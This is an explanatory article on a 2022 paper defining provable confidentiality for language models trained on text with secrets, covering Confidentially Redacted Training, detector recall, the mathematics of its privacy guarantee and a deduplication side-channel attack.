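# Provably Confidential Language Modelling: the 2022 paper by Xuandong Zhao, Lei Li and Yu-Xiang Wang

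## The problem and the definition of confidentiality

*Provably Confidential Language Modelling* describes how to train a language model on text that contains secrets, such as social security numbers, with a mathematical guarantee that the model will not reveal them. Xuandong Zhao, Lei Li and Yu-Xiang Wang wrote it at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and published it in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. They define what it means to keep a secret, which they call confidentiality, and present a training method that meets this definition, Confidentially Redacted Training (CRT).

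### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, at each position, the probability of every possible next token given the tokens before it. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps to make the training text more probable, by minimizing the negative logarithm of its probability.

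This objective does not distinguish between learning the general shape of an English sentence and learning the nine digits of one person's social security number (SSN), since both make the training text more probable. Researchers say a model has memorized a training sequence when its parameters encode the sequence so firmly that the model gives it a very high probability. They call it extraction when someone gets the sequence back out. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the common test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50.

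*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on GPT-2, a 2019 model, that recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. Memorization grows with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the data and the amount of context in the prompt, according to earlier measurements summarized in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025). An exact match with the training data is not always a leak. A model that continues "12345" with "6789" has probably learned to count rather than memorized the sequence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore proposes comparing each match with how well the model predicts similar text that was not in its training data.

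### Differential privacy, and three reasons why it fits badly

The standard remedy is differential privacy (DP), a guarantee about a randomized computation. Let A be the training procedure, whose output is a model, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When epsilon and delta are small, one record hardly changes the odds of any outcome, so nobody who inspects the model can tell with confidence whether the record was in the data. Epsilon works on an exponential scale. In *Bayesian Differential Privacy for Machine Learning*, Triastcyn and Faltings (2019) calculate that, with delta at zero, an attacker who starts from even odds could correctly tell that a person is in the dataset at most 88% of the time when epsilon is 2 and at most 99.33% of the time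 when epsilon is 5.

DP-SGD is the usual way to train a neural network under this guarantee. At each step, it draws a random batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, the direction in which that example would push the parameters. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, which limits the influence of any one example. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise to hide the remaining influence before updating the model.

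The noise reduces accuracy. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2021) trained a small model on a collection of Wikipedia articles and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts new text badly. Ordinary training gave a perplexity of 61, and DP-SGD with an epsilon of about 4.9 gave 306. The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a billion-parameter model trained with DP-SGD from the first step, showed no detectable memorization at an epsilon of 2, but it performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

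Zhao and colleagues accept the mathematics of DP but argue, for three reasons, that it protects the wrong thing. The first is that secrets are sparse. Most of an email contains nothing confidential, yet DP covers all of it, which lowers the model's accuracy to protect sentences that nobody wanted to hide. Shi and colleagues counted every digit in the Wikipedia articles as private, and this private part made up 2.8% of the tokens.

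Someone who types "My SSN is 123-45-6789" into a chat window wants to conceal the digits. Differential privacy (DP) hides the presence of the whole record, so it also conceals the harmless fact that someone typed an SSN there.

The last reason is that one secret can appear in many records, and DP then protects it too weakly. A guarantee of epsilon for one record weakens to k times epsilon for k records. If a phone number occurs in ten messages, a training run with an epsilon of 1 protects it only with an epsilon of 10, which allows those messages to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000 (e to the tenth power). The guarantee in *VaultGemma* has the same limit, because it counts each copy of a repeated 1,024-token sequence in the training mix as a separate unit.

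### The definition

A secret, in the paper's sense, is a run of consecutive tokens within one training example that somebody considers sensitive. The definition of confidentiality keeps the inequality of DP and changes the pair of datasets. Let D be any dataset that contains the secret x in one of its examples, and let D′ be the same dataset with a generic mask in the place of x. The procedure A makes x (ε(x), δ)-confidential if, for every set S of possible models,

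Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε(x) · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε(x) is at most ε for every secret, A ensures (ε, δ)-confidentiality as a whole.

In the SSN example, D contains the full sentence and D′ contains "My SSN is" followed by the mask. Let S be the set of models that complete the prompt "My SSN is" with exactly these nine digits. D′ doesn't contain the number, so suppose that training on it produces such a model only by chance, with a probability of one in a billion. With an epsilon of 1, training on the real sentence can raise this probability to at most 2.7 in a billion, plus delta. Zhao and colleagues set delta to 0.00008 in their experiments, or one in 12,500, which is far larger than the other term. The guarantee therefore allows up to about one training run in 12,500 to produce a model that recites the number, though actual failures may be far rarer.

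The protection is relative to a model trained on text with the secrets masked. An attacker could do nearly as well with that model as with the real one. Confidentiality therefore does not protect a secret that is easy to guess or that the remaining text reveals.

The printed definition also has a small gap. DP bounds the probabilities in both directions, since its inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Zhao and colleagues write their inequality in only one direction, with the real text on the left. This direction matters most because it stops the secret from making a bad outcome much more likely, but the secret could still make some outcome much less likely, and an attacker could learn from that too. DP-SGD bounds both directions, so the gap is in the definition's wording more than in the method.

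The paper adds group confidentiality for secrets that occur more than once. Here D′ masks every secret on a given list at once. The list may hold twenty copies of one access key, or different secrets that reveal one another, such as a street address and its postcode. If the list includes every secret in the dataset, the paper calls this uniform confidentiality. The basic definition also protects every secret, but one at a time, with the others left unmasked in both datasets. As with DP, masking many secrets at once generally means a larger epsilon. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) later built repetition into its basic definition by letting the two datasets differ in every example that contains the secret. It also replaced the ratio of probabilities with a cap on the chance that an attacker picks the true secret out of a set of candidates,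 which is probably easier to explain to the secret's owner.

Bayesian confidentiality adapts an idea from Triastcyn and Faltings, who draw the differing record at random from a distribution, whereas DP has to hold for the worst possible record. In the paper's version, everything in D is fixed except one secret, which is drawn from a distribution μ, such as the uniform distribution over nine-digit numbers. The left side of the inequality then averages over both the secret and the randomness of training. If μ puts all its weight on a single value, this reduces to the basic definition. Because the average includes both the secrets a detector catches and those it misses, the guarantee can reflect that a detector catches most secrets of a given kind. The epsilons in the paper's main comparison of models use this Bayesian definition.

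Zhao and colleagues present Bayesian confidentiality as a measure of how much an attacker could learn if his prior knowledge of the secret is μ, but the formula as written gives a weaker guarantee. For example, a procedure could publish the secret whenever it finds one and a fresh draw from μ whenever it finds a mask. Averaged over μ, the two outputs have the same distribution, so the procedure satisfies the definition with epsilon and delta both at zero, even though it reveals the secret every time. The basic definition would rule out this procedure, as would a stricter variant in Triastcyn and Faltings that bounds the loss jointly over the output and the record drawn. DP-SGD does not behave this way, but a Bayesian epsilon is still weaker evidence than the same figure for a single named secret.

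### Confidentiality and DP

A procedure that satisfies DP also ensures confidentiality, because masking part of a record replaces it with another record. The privacy parameters stay the same if the DP guarantee covers replacing one record with another. But Zhao and colleagues describe DP as covering the addition or removal of a record. Under that definition, a replacement requires one removal and one addition, so epsilon can double. Mahloujifar, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Machine Learning with Privacy for Protected Attributes* that replacement is the stricter standard, but that researchers commonly report guarantees for adding or removing a record.

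Confidentiality does not imply differential privacy (DP). Suppose someone masks every secret by hand and then trains a model on the result without adding noise. After masking, D and D′ are identical, so the procedure is (0, 0)-confidential, which is the best possible score. It has no useful DP guarantee, since the model can still memorize the rest of each sentence and so reveal that the record was in the data. The paper considers this a merit of the definition, which is meant to protect a secret's content but not hide its existence.

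Confidentiality also allows epsilon to differ from secret to secret, whereas DP uses one epsilon for the worst case over all records. For this, the 2022 paper points to personalized DP, which it credits to Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth. The definition takes the same form, since ε(x) belongs to a fixed secret and holds for every dataset that contains it. Wang's earlier paper, *Per-instance Differential Privacy* (2017), instead proposed calculating the privacy loss of one particular person in one particular dataset. That work may well have shaped his thinking, but the 2022 paper does not cite it. Unlike ε(x), the per-instance loss depends on the whole dataset, so publishing it can itself leak data. *Privately Publishable Per-instance Privacy* (2021) set out to solve this problem.

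### Confidentiality and selective DP

The definition is closest to selective differential privacy (S-DP), which Shi and colleagues published at the same conference. In S-DP, a policy function marks each token as sensitive or not, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in the sensitive tokens of one record. For example, "My ID is 123" and "My ID is 456" are neighbours, but "Hello there" and "Hi there" are not, because no sensitive token changes. S-DP uses the same inequality as DP.

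S-DP compares a secret with another secret, whereas confidentiality compares it with a mask. Using a mask allows redaction before training to improve the guarantee, even if the detector is imperfect. If the detector recognizes "123-45-6789" but misses a number spelled out in words, these two secrets may form a neighbouring pair under S-DP. After redaction, one dataset has a mask and the other still has the spelled-out number, so the datasets still differ and the guarantee is no better. When the comparison is with a mask, redacting a detected secret makes the two datasets identical, which gives that secret an epsilon of zero. Zhao and colleagues add in their appendix that they would not know how to define an epsilon for each secret, or a Bayesian version, if they followed the S-DP definition.

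Zhao, Li and Wang also assign S-DP an infinite epsilon whenever the detector is imperfect. The training algorithm of Shi and colleagues adds noise only when it processes tokens that the detector has marked. A secret that the detector misses goes through ordinary training, which does not limit its effect on the model, so no finite epsilon covers it. This lack of a bound does not mean that the model will certainly recite the secret, and the S-DP theorem still holds for the tokens that the detector marked. Shi and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the privacy of undetected attributes "may not be guaranteed".

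The two groups also disagreed about plain redaction. Shi and colleagues plotted it at an infinite epsilon, whereas Zhao and colleagues observe that with a perfect detector it satisfies S-DP with an epsilon of zero. Zhao and colleagues were right, and *Just Fine-tune Twice* (Shi, Shea and colleagues, 2022), the sequel to the first S-DP paper, gives redacted training (0, 0) too. The sequel also corrects the first paper's claim that its epsilons are comparable with those of DP. According to the sequel, an epsilon of 1 under S-DP can't be called stronger or weaker than an epsilon of 2 under DP, because the two bound different comparisons. The same caution applies when comparing an epsilon for confidentiality with one for DP or S-DP.

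### The objection from context

All of this assumes that someone can identify the secret. A few months before the conference, Brown and colleagues argued that for most private information nobody can. In their main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob replies, "What are you going to do about the custody of the kids?" He later tells Charlie the news. Bob's question reveals the divorce, though no word in it is sensitive by itself. Deleting all of Alice's messages would still leave the secret in Bob's. Their other examples include the Panama Papers, which some 300 journalists discussed among themselves for a year before publication. Removing duplicates would not have protected that secret, because the journalists' messages were about the same subject but worded differently.

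The examples reflect a view that privacy depends on who is allowed to learn what, and in which setting. Bob is allowed to know about the divorce, but a chatbot's users are not. Brown and colleagues say the ideal would be "secret-level" DP, under which a model is insensitive to any one piece of private information wherever it occurs, but that this would require knowing exactly where each secret begins and ends. They conclude that developers should train language models on text that its writers meant for the public.

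Confidentiality comes close to that ideal for secrets with clear boundaries, and it covers more than the SSN example suggests. A secret needs no fixed format. A whole sentence about a divorce qualifies if somebody lists it, and group confidentiality can cover Alice's message together with both of Bob's. The definition also doesn't depend on a detector. An SSN written in words is as much a secret as one written in digits, and a method that doesn't protect it doesn't satisfy the definition. S-DP, by contrast, takes the marking of sensitive text as given.

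But someone still has to specify which text is secret. Ganesh and colleagues, whose definition has the same requirement, call this perhaps the most challenging part of using it. Marking more text hides more, but it also makes the model worse. In the sequel to their first S-DP paper, Shi and colleagues ran increasingly strict detectors over the divorce dialogue. One that masks names hides Alice but leaves the divorce and Bob's question about custody visible. To hide that question, they had to mask pronouns, subjects and objects everywhere. In the first paper, they had measured the effect of such masking on the Wikipedia articles. GPT-2 reached a perplexity of 20.5 without protection, 24.3 with names, dates and similar entities masked, and 38.7 with the wider marking, which removed about a third of all tokens.

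The text around a mask can also identify a person. Mahloujifar and colleagues give the example of a photograph of the Batmobile with its licence plate blurred, where anyone can still guess the owner. Confidentiality does not prevent this, because it permits a model to memorize everything outside the mask. The definition also treats a secret the same way whether the model serves Bob or a stranger.

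Brown and colleagues concede that redaction is useful for private information that is well defined, stays the same over time and does not depend on context. Zhao and colleagues chose phone numbers, email addresses and booking references as the secrets for their experiments, and these mostly fit that description.

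## Preparing the text and training the model

CRT uses ordinary training on text that looks harmless. In text that may contain secrets, an automatic detector first masks the secrets it can find, and CRT then trains on that text with DP-SGD. The detector's recall is the share of real secrets that it marks, and its precision is the share of its marks that are real secrets.

Zhao and colleagues use a simulated customer-service chat to show why redaction alone is not enough. The customer gives his name and shipping address, and the support bot replies with a tracking number. A detector with 90% recall and high precision misses some of these details, while one with 100% recall but poor precision masks so much harmless text that the rest is useless for training.

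CRT therefore uses two detectors. The main detector determines what to mask. The conservative detector flags far more text, but its flags only determine which records need noisy training. Its false alarms make the model less accurate but don't remove any words.

### The algorithm, step by step

The algorithm starts from text already split into records, the units that DP-SGD protects. The table shows the preparation of a corpus of five one-sentence records. In the last record, "Summer" is a person's name.

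| Record | After deduplication and redaction | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| "My SSN is 123-45-6789." | "My SSN is" and a mask | Private |
| "My SSN is 123-45-6789." | A mask alone | Private |
| "Ring me on five five five, oh one nine two." | Unchanged | Private |
| "What time do you open?" | Unchanged | Public |
| "Ask for Summer at the desk." | Unchanged | Public |

CRT first deduplicates the text. It keeps one of the two copies of the SSN sentence and replaces the other with a mask, so the number of records stays the same.

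The main detector then marks spans in the text, and CRT replaces each one with a mask. Here the detector finds the SSN but misses the phone number, whose digits are written as words, and the name, which could also be a season. Deduplication happens before redaction, so sentences that redaction makes identical all stay in the data. If another customer had written "My SSN is 987-65-4321", the corpus would now contain two copies of "My SSN is" followed by a mask.

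CRT then puts every record in which either detector has marked something into a private set, and the rest into a public set. The conservative detector flags the spelled-out phone number, so that record becomes private with its text intact. As printed, the algorithm looks for these marks in the redacted text, where masks have already replaced what the main detector found. This check therefore works only if a mask counts as a mark.

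Training alternates between the public and private sets for a chosen number of rounds. In each round, the model first makes one pass over the public set with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then trains on the private set with DP-SGD for one epoch. An epoch here means enough random batches to draw each private record once on average, rather than the usual single pass over the data, because the privacy analysis of DP-SGD depends on random batches. Any one private record has a roughly 37% chance of not appearing in a given epoch, while others appear several times.

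The SSN is the safest because the training text no longer contains it. The phone number remains in full, and only DP-SGD's limits and noise keep the model from memorizing it. Summer's name has no protection, because both detectors missed it and ordinary training includes it in every round.

### Choosing the tools

In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues found duplicates with SHA-1, a function that turns any text into a 160-bit fingerprint. Identical records have identical fingerprints, so a program can find them without comparing every pair. However, even a missing full stop changes the fingerprint, so this method misses records that are only nearly identical.

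Near-duplicate matching, which CRT also allows, catches such variants. It takes more computation and can treat distinct sentences as duplicates, since two customers' SSN sentences may differ only in the number. Neither method is likely to detect an SSN repeated in two quite different sentences.

Zhao and colleagues built both detectors from one named-entity model, which labels names, places and similar items in text and scores each label. They ran it with score thresholds of 0.3 and 0.9, using the setting that flagged less text as the main detector and the one that flagged more as the conservative detector. On 200 records they labelled by hand, recall was about 90% for the main detector and 100% for the conservative one, though 200 records is a small sample for a claim of perfect recall.

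Someone who has no conservative detector can treat every record as private. The public set is then empty, so DP-SGD adds noise even when the model trains on "What time do you open?", but it also covers the secrets that the main detector misses, including Summer's name.

### Mistakes that undermine the guarantee

The proof compares the real corpus with a copy in which a mask replaces the secret, and it works only if this replacement changes very little else in the data that reaches the model. An appendix describes several programming mistakes that can make it change more.

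Redacting the text before splitting it can make a single missed secret affect many records. Suppose a programmer redacts the text and then cuts it into records of 100 tokens. A secret that the detector misses may take up eight tokens in the real corpus, but only one in a copy where it is masked. All the later text in the copy then moves forward by seven tokens, so every later record differs between the two versions. The basic DP-SGD guarantee covers a difference in only one record.

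The split should also leave sentences whole. If one record ends with "My SSN is 123-45" and the next begins with "6789", the detectors may recognize neither half. Even if the number were masked, the masking would change two records, which weakens the guarantee. Deduplication also misses copies of a sentence that the split cuts in different places, because they no longer match.

Duplicates and secrets need the same mask. If a record consists only of a phone number and occurs twice, deduplication leaves one number and one mask. A comparison copy with a mask in place of one of the two numbers has no duplicate number to remove, so it also ends up with one number and one mask. The two versions are then identical, so the model can't reveal any difference between them. With separate symbols for duplicates and secrets, they would still differ in one record.

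Masked records can't safely go in the public set, even though their secrets have been removed. In the phone number example, the record goes into the private set in the real corpus, where it contains the number, but would go into the public set in the comparison copy, where the number is masked. The two public sets would then differ by a whole record, and ordinary training adds no noise to hide the difference.

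Finally, a batch should never mix the two sets. An ordinary training step on a mixed batch would give the private records no protection. Running DP-SGD on the whole batch would protect the secrets but also add noise to the gradients from the public text, which CRT tries to avoid.

### How well detectors work in 2025 and 2026

CRT does not protect a secret that both detectors miss, so it depends heavily on recall, especially the conservative detector's. Recent tests suggest that recall near 100% is realistic for SSNs and other items with a fixed format, but not for names, addresses and facts that a reader has to infer.

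*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines fixed text patterns with a named-entity model, found every SSN and IP address in two sets of test documents, but that all the models in the study did badly on locations when the text was unfamiliar. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, while two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74% and 77%. Presidio found just 2% of the items that appeared only in part in the text.

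A high overall score can hide such gaps. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a free detector for personal information, and reported a token-level recall of 98% on a synthetic test set in six languages. On short English examples, its recall for phone numbers was 92% when a clue such as "This is my home landline number" came before the number, 57% when the clue came after it and 32% when the number stood alone. Splitting a chat into one record per message removes such clues, because the question "What's your number?" and the reply end up in different records. When the examples spelled out digits as words, as in the phone number above, recall was 67%.

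Recall also falls on text unlike the data a detector was built for. Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, trained detectors on one collection of synthetic text and tested them on English text from elsewhere. *Mind the Gap* made a similar comparison for Presidio, and Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks. The tests use different definitions of a correct detection, so the percentages below are comparable within a row but not between rows.

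| Test | Detector | What counts as a find | Recall on easier text | Recall on harder text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garza and colleagues | A model based on BERT | The right span, under any label | 98% (same collection) | 74% (outside data) |
| *Mind the Gap* | Presidio | Any overlap, with the right label | 89% (familiar text) | 78% (unfamiliar text) |
| Uppala | Privacy Filter | Exactly the right characters | 85% (general synthetic text) | 49% (financial documents) |

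Counting any overlap is generous, because a detector that marks half a phone number gets full credit while the other half stays in the text. Presidio's precision hardly changed between the two sets (76% and 74%), so its mistakes on unfamiliar text were mostly missed items, which leave secrets in the training data.

In Uppala's tests, Privacy Filter's recall was even lower, at 28%, for people's names in general English text. Part of this shortfall may be deliberate, since OpenAI trained the filter to mark private individuals but not public figures.

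Measured recall varies even for one detector on one kind of text. Uppala measured 81% to 82% for Privacy Filter on synthetic legal and medical text, but *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports only 64% to 67% for the same detector on legal and medical text. The detector that *GLiNER2-PII* introduces reached 72% on the legal texts and 68% on the medical ones. Anyone who uses CRT should therefore measure recall on a sample of their own data.

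Labelled data of this kind can also improve the detector. When OpenAI trained Privacy Filter further on a tenth of the training examples from a set of synthetic legal questions and medical consultations, its token recall on that set rose from 80% to 96%. Users can also trade precision for recall in Privacy Filter, so they could make both of CRT's detectors from it, as Zhao and colleagues did with their model.

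More recall usually means more false alarms. In *GLiNER2-PII*, about three quarters of the items that Privacy Filter marked were wrong. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) notes that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag much harmless text in practice. False alarms from a conservative detector would move more of the corpus into the private set, bringing CRT closer to running DP-SGD on everything.

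Recall is measured against hand labels, so if a labeller overlooks a secret, a detector that also misses it can still have perfect recall. In *REDACTIONBENCH*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents. The participants masked 89% of the items that the researchers considered sensitive in any context, but only 48% of those whose sensitivity depends on context. Some masked nearly all of the context-dependent items and others hardly any.

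The same study scored 35 detectors and language models by how much of the clearly sensitive material they covered, with penalties for masking the wrong text. On the documents that participants had also redacted, the best models scored 0.81 out of 1, while the participants' majority choices scored 0.77. Over all 200 documents, which included code and server logs, the best average was 0.71, and Privacy Filter scored 0.58.

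Masking works worst when a secret can be inferred from the text as a whole. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested which sensitive facts a language model could still infer from 514 real essays and emails after redaction. Masking removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model that chose the words to mask. Rewriting each text twice with GPT-5-mini removed 81% of them, but kept only 38% of the harmless facts. If a corpus is full of such secrets, it is safer to treat every record as private when using CRT.

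## What the guarantee promises and when it holds

How well CRT protects a secret depends on which detector finds it. Zhao and colleagues prove the guarantee in their main result, Theorem 8, by combining three propositions. They start from the (ε, δ)-DP guarantee of the DP-SGD steps, which covers all rounds of private training together. For a single secret, there are three cases.

| Which detector marks the secret | Guarantee for that secret |
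|---|---|
| The main detector | (0, 0) |
| Only the conservative detector | (ε, δ) |
| Neither | None, unless another mark makes the record private |

The proof compares training on the real corpus with training on a copy in which a mask replaces the secret. If the main detector marks the secret, redaction makes the two corpora identical, so no one can learn anything about the secret from the models.

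If only the conservative detector marks the secret, the two runs differ in one private record. Ordinary training on the public set adds no noise, but it updates a given model the same way in both runs, so it can't reveal anything about the record that the model didn't already contain. Only the DP-SGD steps use the record, and their DP guarantee limits its effect to a factor of e^ε plus δ. This ε must be the value for replacing a record, not for adding or removing one.

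The (0, 0) guarantee in the table holds only if hiding one piece of text doesn't change what else gets redacted. A named-entity model uses context, so hiding a phone number could change whether it detects the name next to it. The two versions of the record would then still differ after redaction, and the guarantee would be (ε, δ).

### Several secrets at once

Group confidentiality compares the real corpus with a copy that masks every secret on a list. Only the secrets that the main detector misses affect the bound. If they are in m different private records, changing those records one at a time multiplies the bound by e^ε at each step, so the group epsilon is mε.

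For example, if a list contains 20 SSNs, each in a different record, and the detector catches 18 of them, the group epsilon is 2ε instead of 20ε. Two missed secrets in the same record count once, because DP-SGD limits the effect of the whole record.

In the preprint, this part of Theorem 8 refers to the proportion of secrets the detector "detects", but Proposition 5 uses the proportion it misses. The argument only works with the missed proportion, because with the detected proportion a better detector would give a weaker guarantee.

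Delta grows too, because each additional missed secret multiplies the total so far by e^ε and adds another δ. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0.00008, the total is about 0.0003 for two missed secrets and 0.007 for five. For ten it exceeds 1, and because no probability is greater than 1, the bound no longer rules anything out.

Later work analyses the whole group at once, which avoids this step-by-step argument. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) gives a procedure for computing the guarantee. Apart from small numerical errors, its results are the best possible if an attacker can see the model after every training step. *Optimal group privacy for dp-sgd* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2025) also derives tight bounds. Users of CRT could use these calculations without changing how they train the model.

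### The average over secrets

According to the abstract, redaction "amplifies" the confidentiality guarantee. This claim is about Bayesian confidentiality, which averages over a secret drawn at random from a distribution μ. Let γ be the probability that the main detector misses such a secret, and q the probability that the run on the masked copy produces a model in some set S.

If the detector catches the secret, the real run produces a model in S with the same probability q. If it misses the secret, this probability is at most e^ε · q + δ. The average is therefore at most

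(1 − γ) · q + γ · (e^ε · q + δ) = (1 + γ(e^ε − 1)) · q + γδ.

The Bayesian epsilon is log(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)), the natural logarithm of the factor in front of q, and the new delta is γδ. The table shows the result for three miss rates. Zhao and colleagues measured a miss rate of about 10% for their main detector. The other two are close to the miss rates of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on synthetic text (2%) and financial documents (51%).

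| Miss rate of the main detector | DP-SGD epsilon of 1 | DP-SGD epsilon of 3 | DP-SGD epsilon of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.034 | 0.32 | 4.10 |
| 10% | 0.159 | 1.07 | 5.70 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 2.36 | 7.31 |

Redaction helps most when the DP-SGD guarantee is already strong. With a miss rate of 10%, it reduces an epsilon of 1 by 84% but an epsilon of 8 by only 29%. When epsilon is small, the formula roughly multiplies it by the miss rate. When epsilon is large, the formula subtracts a nearly fixed amount, about 2.3 for a miss rate of 10%, so a good detector can't make up for very weak noise.

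For an epsilon of 1 and a miss rate of 10%, Zhao and colleagues report a Bayesian epsilon of 0.12, while the formula gives 0.159. This is probably because they hold delta at 0.00008, while the formula also divides delta by ten. One DP-SGD run satisfies many pairs of epsilon and delta, and a larger delta allows a smaller epsilon. They could therefore start from a delta of 0.0008, where the run's epsilon is below 1, and still end at 0.00008. A starting epsilon of about 0.82 would produce the reported 0.12.

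The Bayesian epsilon is an average across secrets, and no individual secret has that value. If the detector misses 10% of secrets and DP-SGD has an epsilon of 1, the detected secrets have an epsilon of zero and the missed ones have an epsilon of 1. A customer whose phone number was missed gets no benefit from the detection of other people's numbers.

Measured recall may also be the wrong number to put into the formula. The Bayesian definition fixes the whole dataset except for the value of one secret, so γ is strictly the share of possible values that the detector would miss in one particular sentence. A recall test counts misses across many sentences. If a detector overlooks the number in "Ring me on" followed by ten digits, it may do so whatever the digits are. The miss rate for that record is then 100%, and redaction doesn't improve its guarantee. An overall miss rate of 10% can be an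 average of sentences where the detector always succeeds and sentences where it always fails.

### How good the conservative detector has to be

The guarantee has no finite epsilon for a secret in the public set, so Zhao and colleagues add the conservative detector's miss rate to delta. This is valid for a secret drawn at random, because the bound fails only when the detector misses the secret, and even then no outcome can have a probability above 1. The rate means little for one named secret, because the detector has either marked or missed it.

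The guarantee works only if the detector's miss rate is tiny. The paper's delta is 0.00008, so a detector that misses one secret in a thousand would contribute more than ten times as much to the total delta as DP-SGD does.

The evidence for such a low miss rate is a test on 200 hand-labelled records, in which the conservative detector missed nothing. If each record contained one secret and the records were a random sample, a detector with a true miss rate of 1.5% would still have about a 5% chance of missing none. The test therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 1.5%. This is a standard statistical calculation that does not come from the paper. Adding 0.015 to delta would make it almost 190 times as large and allow the guarantee to fail in about one training run in 66.

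Showing by the same method that the miss rate is below 0.00008 would require labelling about 37,500 secrets and finding that the detector missed none. If it missed one, the number would rise to about 59,000. A company with a large budget could label that many, but the labels themselves would need an error rate well below one in 10,000.

Sampling error matters much less for the main detector. If it missed 20 of 200 secrets, its true miss rate is probably between 7% and 15%. With a DP-SGD epsilon of 1, the Bayesian epsilon is then between about 0.11 and 0.23, which is still a strong guarantee.

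Treating every record as private removes the problem of missed secrets but requires noisy training on the whole corpus. It is the safer choice for anyone who needs a guarantee with a delta as small as the paper's, unless the secrets have a format so regular that a fixed pattern can catch them all.

### What deduplication adds to the proof

Deduplication reduces the group epsilon for repeated records. Suppose 20 records contain the same sentence with the same SSN, and the main detector misses it. Without deduplication, masking all 20 copies changes 20 records, so the group epsilon is 20ε. With exact-match deduplication, CRT keeps one copy and replaces the other 19 with masks. In the comparison dataset, the 20 masked sentences are also identical, so CRT again keeps one and replaces 19. The two training sets then differ in only one record, so the group epsilon is ε.

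This works only when the whole record is the same. Consider two cases that exact matching handles badly.

A customer might write "My SSN is 123-45-6789" and later "Please correct my file, the number is 123-45-6789". The sentences differ, so both survive deduplication. If the main detector misses the number in both, the group epsilon is 2ε. The basic definition gives ε, but only for a comparison between the real corpus and one where the number still appears in one of the two sentences. A model trained on that second corpus could also output the number.

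In the other case, two customers write "My SSN is 123-45-6789" and "My SSN is 987-65-4321". The main detector catches both numbers, but the group epsilon is ε rather than the expected zero. CRT deduplicates records before redacting them, so both records survive in the real corpus. In the comparison copy, the numbers are masked from the start, so the sentences are identical and CRT replaces one with a mask alone. The two training sets therefore differ in one record. If a thousand customers used the same sentence with different numbers, the sets would differ in 999 records.

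This second discrepancy is mostly harmless. Any other two distinct numbers that the detector catches would produce exactly the same training data, so the model can't learn the digits. For exact matching, CRT could avoid the discrepancy by redacting first and deduplicating afterwards.

### Near-duplicates and planted records

Near-duplicate matching, which the paper also allows, is a more serious problem for the proof. DP-SGD's privacy guarantee applies to its input data, which here has already been deduplicated. If changing one original record makes deduplication remove many others, the input datasets differ in many records, and the stated epsilon is too low.

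Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, turned this into an attack. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, and did not target CRT. They chose one photograph and created 256 altered versions, each a near-duplicate of the original but not of any other version. Deduplication keeps all 256 unless the original is also in the data, in which case it removes them as copies of the original.

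The researchers then trained 128 models with DP-SGD, on datasets that either did or did not contain the original before deduplication. An attacker only had to check whether a model had learned the planted images. The researchers used the success rate of this attack to calculate the smallest epsilon that the whole procedure could actually have.

| Epsilon stated for DP-SGD | Real epsilon of the whole procedure |
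|---|---|
| 1 | At least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | At least 17 |
| 3 | At least 22 |

The attacker must be able to add records to the training data and know roughly how the deduplication works. Both conditions are plausible for a model trained on customer messages or public web pages, but less so for one trained on a closed archive.

Exact matching that keeps one copy is much less exposed. Debenedetti and colleagues tested their attack on models trained in the ordinary way, at a setting where it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 photographs that were not in the training data. It identified 90% of the training photographs when near-duplicate matching kept one copy and 41% when exact matching did. The best attack on models trained without deduplication identified 6%.

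Even the 41% probably overstates the risk for CRT. The attackers had planted a copy of the photograph with a wrong label, and the deduplication compared only the images, so the choice of which copy to keep affected what the model learned. Text records for a language model have no separate label, so it makes no difference which of two identical copies stays. Because CRT replaces the extra copies with masks, changing one record before exact deduplication changes at most one record afterwards, and the proof for a single secret still holds.

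Deduplicating before running the main detector adds to the danger when near-duplicates are matched, because deduplication works on the real secret even if the detector later catches it. An attacker could plant sentences that count as near-duplicates of a record only if its secret has a certain value. If neither detector flags the planted sentences, any that survive deduplication go into the public set, and no noise hides whether they were removed. The proof would then give no finite epsilon.

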